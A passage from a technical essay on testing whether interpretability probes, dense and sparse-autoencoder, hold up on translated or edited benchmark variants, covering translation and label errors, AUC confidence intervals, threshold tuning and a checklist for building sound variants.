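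That is mildly reassuring for comparisons between two probes on the same translations, which should be safer than either probe's absolute score. But all eight systems were language models answering questions, and the same bad translation may affect a dense probe and an SAE probe differently.

The Icelandic audit shows that the translation method can matter a lot. Three linguistically trained raters found no valid items in a sample of 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark. They judged about 20% of one machine-translated set of science questions valid, compared with 55% of another version that its makers had adapted to Icelandic. They found no severely flawed items in the sample from a benchmark that people had translated and adapted. The raters often disagreed about how bad an item was, and their worst category included clumsy language that a model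 might still understand.

Other audits found lower rates. An audit of translated and original Arabic benchmarks in *Jais 3* (2026) removed 5.3% of 69,168 items, ranging from 0.6% to 18.2% by benchmark. For *PISA-Bench* (2025), native speakers checked 50 items that GPT-4 had translated into five widely spoken languages. They judged 76% (Spanish) to 88% (French) of the translations error-free and found only five major mistakes in total.

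Software can catch some faults. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) found that 3.26% of the HellaSwag items in EU20 had an empty answer option in at least one language, which a few lines of code can detect. Comparing the numbers in each text with those in its translation is almost as easy, but *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* reports that this check misses translations that keep a number but drop what it describes. Only reading uncovered those cases, and nobody knows how many remain. For a probe test, bilingual readers should therefore relabel a sample of both the originals and the translations without seeing the existing labels.

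### A variant can carry a cue of its own

The French living-room set may have this fault. Its best latent was number 51330, the one described as detecting laboratory materials. Kantamneni and colleagues did not settle whether the description or the test set was wrong.

Chance is a poor explanation for latent 51330's AUC of 0.648 on the French set. If the set has 150 positives and 150 negatives, a latent unrelated to the label would have an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.033. Latent 51330 scored more than four standard errors above that, which would be surprising even for the best of eight latents.

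The latent's English AUC was 0.73, so whatever it responds to was probably in the texts before translation. For example, the positives could come largely from fiction or property listings and the negatives from everything else. Many latents would then separate the classes without detecting a living room, and might still do so in French. Hard negatives, such as texts about kitchens and bedrooms, would make it much harder for these latents to separate the classes.

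One fairly quick check is to read the French texts on which the latent fires most strongly, since a description written from English examples may not fit them. Another is to delete every French expression for "living room", train a classifier on the words of half the texts and test it on the rest. If it still predicts the label well, the two classes differ in some other way, and we can't attribute a probe's score on this set to detecting living rooms alone.

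### The original labels can be wrong

Every variant that reuses a benchmark's labels also repeats their mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) checked a translated set of school arithmetic problems and had to change 22 of the English source questions, or 8.8%, mostly because they were ambiguous. One question about a duration did not specify that the answer should be in minutes, and translating a question like that into ten languages would repeat the ambiguity in each of them.

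It is harder to tell which of CoLA's grammaticality labels are wrong. The vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B differed from 25% of the labels, while five doctoral students in linguistics disagreed with only 13%. The sampling error on the 25% figure is about 1.4 percentage points, too small to explain the gap, so the models' vote probably differed from many labels that trained people would accept.

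Suppose that 13% of the labels really are wrong and that the vote makes its mistakes independently of them. If the vote is wrong on a fraction m of the sentences, the rate of disagreement is

0.13(1 − m) + 0.87m = 0.25

which gives m ≈ 0.16. On these assumptions, the vote is wrong more often than the labels it is supposed to correct, and only about 44% of the disagreements are real label errors. The linguists presumably made mistakes as well. The true error rate of the labels could then be lower, which would make the vote look worse.

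If three models made mistakes independently, each would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time for their majority vote to be wrong 16% of the time. That error rate seems too high for judging English grammar, so the models probably share many of their mistakes, and a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the models make.

The prompt's demand for correct punctuation is one likely source. The same researchers wrote in their earlier post that they added it because the models had accepted sentences without a full stop. CoLA's labels concern whether a sentence is acceptable English, which has little to do with full stops. Rare constructions are probably another source. CoLA accepts "This hat I believe that he was wearing", which puts the object first for emphasis. The sentence reads oddly, and the researchers list it among those their SAE latent marked as ungrammatical.

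This also weakens the evidence that the latent is more robust to bad labels than a dense probe. That evidence came from the sentences where the models' vote disagreed with the label. If more than half of those labels were right, some of the apparent robustness was agreement with the models' errors.

Newer models are better at checking translations, but they still fall short of people. Thellmann and colleagues compared the translation errors that models and professional translators marked in the same 225 texts. On a scale where 1.0 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 reached 0.55 and GPT-4o-mini 0.15. Much of the disagreement was about where an error begins and ends. When judging only whether each item passed a fixed checklist, GPT-5.2 agreed with human reviewers on 165 of 178 items.

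A model vote is therefore useful for choosing which items people should reread, and unsafe as a replacement for their labels. The readers should also see a random sample of items on which vote and label agree, because mistakes common to both are invisible otherwise. (The audit in *Jais 3* has a similar blind spot, since it does not detect faults in items that all of its selected models answered correctly.)

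### A few hundred texts leave a wide margin

Kantamneni and colleagues scored each variant on 300 texts. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error of an AUC of A from n₁ positives and n₂ negatives:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. Both terms are needed because each text appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

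The living-room latent's French score, A, is 0.64. Assuming 150 texts in each class, Q₁ is 0.471, Q₂ is 0.500 and the standard error is 0.032, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.58 to 0.70. That interval is well below the English score of 0.99, but it is too wide to show whether latent 51330, at 0.648, is really better. Narrowing it to ±0.02 would take about 2,900 texts in total.

Two probes that score the same texts share much of their luck, so the difference between them is more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

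SE · √(2(1 − r))

If r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.014, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.028. The 0.024 gain from pruning latents on the living-room task would still be within that margin. A researcher can avoid guessing r by resampling the texts with replacement a thousand times and recomputing both AUCs each time to get an interval for the difference.

Adding more texts does not increase the number of tasks. A two-sided sign test assumes that two kinds of probe are equally good and treats each task as a fair coin toss between them. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction.

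| Wins for one probe, out of 8 tasks | p |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.29 |

Only a win on all eight tasks would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Even that result would overstate the evidence, because the tasks are not independent. Three use names from the same dataset of historical figures, and three look for a phrase in translated text. Counting each of these groups once leaves four tasks, and winning all four gives p = 0.125. The comparison between dense and SAE probes on these variants therefore gives reasonable grounds to doubt that SAE probes are more robust, but it is weak evidence of how much worse they are in general.

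### Tuning on the original set

Researchers usually choose a probe's training settings, such as how heavily to penalise large weights, by comparing scores on validation texts. If those texts come from the original set, they contain the same cue as the training texts. In the worked example with Gaussian coordinates, a probe that used only the concept would score 0.76 on the original set and be rejected in favour of the one that scored 0.99. On the variant with an uninformative cue, the rejected probe would still score 0.76, while the selected one would score 0.59.

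A fixed threshold can also make results on a variant misleading. Suppose the positives score on average 3 standard deviations above the negatives, and a researcher sets the threshold so that 5% of the original negatives exceed it. The probe then catches 91% of the positives. If translation lowers every score by one standard deviation, the probe catches only 64%, while the AUC stays at 0.983. Whether the probe has failed depends on whether someone can reset the threshold before using the probe.

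Resetting requires variant texts that are not used for the final score. Artetxe and colleagues call their first adjustment of the constants "a form of cheating", because they used the same texts to choose the constants and to measure accuracy. For their final results, they chose the constants on one part of XNLI and measured accuracy on another. The tuning part can't be tiny, because with 50 negatives, a false-alarm rate of 5% depends on only two or three texts.

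Researchers should also report the score at the old threshold, since it shows what would happen if nobody noticed that the texts had changed.

### Edits that the experimenter chooses

Whoever builds a variant chooses the edit, language, tool and texts. If they try several versions and publish the most striking one, the result will be exaggerated even if they don't intend to mislead. For example, if five harmless edits are each tested on a separate sample of texts, and each AUC has a standard error of 0.032, the lowest of the five AUCs will on average be about 0.037 too low.

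Choosing which results to investigate has a similar effect. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for explanations on three tasks where the SAE probe had done poorly. Some tasks in such a group will have scored poorly partly through bad luck, so the same probe would tend to score slightly better on a new sample of texts. This effect is far too small to explain the fall on the living-room task, but it could more easily explain small gains from pruning.

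The remedy is to write down the edits, the labels and the main score before running any probe, and to report every edit. Translating the same texts into several languages would also show how much the results depend on the language. For the living-room task, a researcher could translate the 300 texts into all 15 languages in which Kantamneni and colleagues tested the phrase.

### Do artificial edits predict failure on real texts?

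Translated text differs slightly from text originally written in the same language, and a probe or model can handle one better than the other. Artetxe and colleagues tested this by having native speakers write 2,490 new inference pairs in Spanish. Training XLM-R on machine-translated Spanish instead of the original English raised its accuracy on translated Spanish pairs from 85.5% to 87.5%. On the pairs written in Spanish, accuracy rose only from 81.0% to 81.3%, which is within the noise. Someone with only the translated set would have thought the model had improved at Spanish.

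For probes, the closest evidence comes from a test in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The probes use activations from Llama-3.1-8B to classify each token of English and Japanese messages as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on three sets: more messages of the same kind, a mixture that included synthetic messages closer to real ones in format and class balance, and real messages from Rakuten's users.

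The real messages varied more in format and length and had a different mix of personal information. SAE probes found a larger share of the personal information in these messages, but Kantamneni and colleagues found the reverse pattern on their constructed variants.

Goodfire's result does not show that artificial edits give the wrong answer, because both the task and the SAE were different. Goodfire trained its SAE on English and Japanese text, which could have protected it from the kind of failure seen in the living-room latent. Goodfire also reports that its SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data from the training distribution, and that a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task did as well or better on real messages. Nobody outside the two companies can repeat the test, because the messages are private.

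The three test sets are still a good design. If the middle set ranked the probes in the same order as the real messages did, this would be some evidence that a constructed shift can stand in for a real one. Repeating the comparison over many tasks would show how often the rankings agree. A living-room study could similarly add texts about living rooms by French authors to its translated texts.

### A specification for a sound variant

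A researcher can avoid most of these faults by building the variant as follows.

1. State what the label means after the edit. "Mentions a living room" survives translation, while "contains the words 'living room'" does not.
2. Put both classes through the same process, and translate each item as a whole.
3. Have two people relabel 200 originals and 200 edited texts without seeing the labels, and report both rates of agreement.
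4. Score simple cues on the variant by themselves, including length, the last character and a classifier that sees only the words.
5. Add a control edit, such as back-translation, that disturbs the text but leaves the language and the concept alone.
6. Fix the edits and the main score in advance, and report all of them.
7. Keep separate variant texts for refitting, for setting thresholds and for the final score, with all versions of a text in the same part.
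8. Use enough texts for the difference that matters, and give an interval for the difference between probes.
9. Include at least one set of texts that nobody edited, from the setting in which the probe is meant to work.
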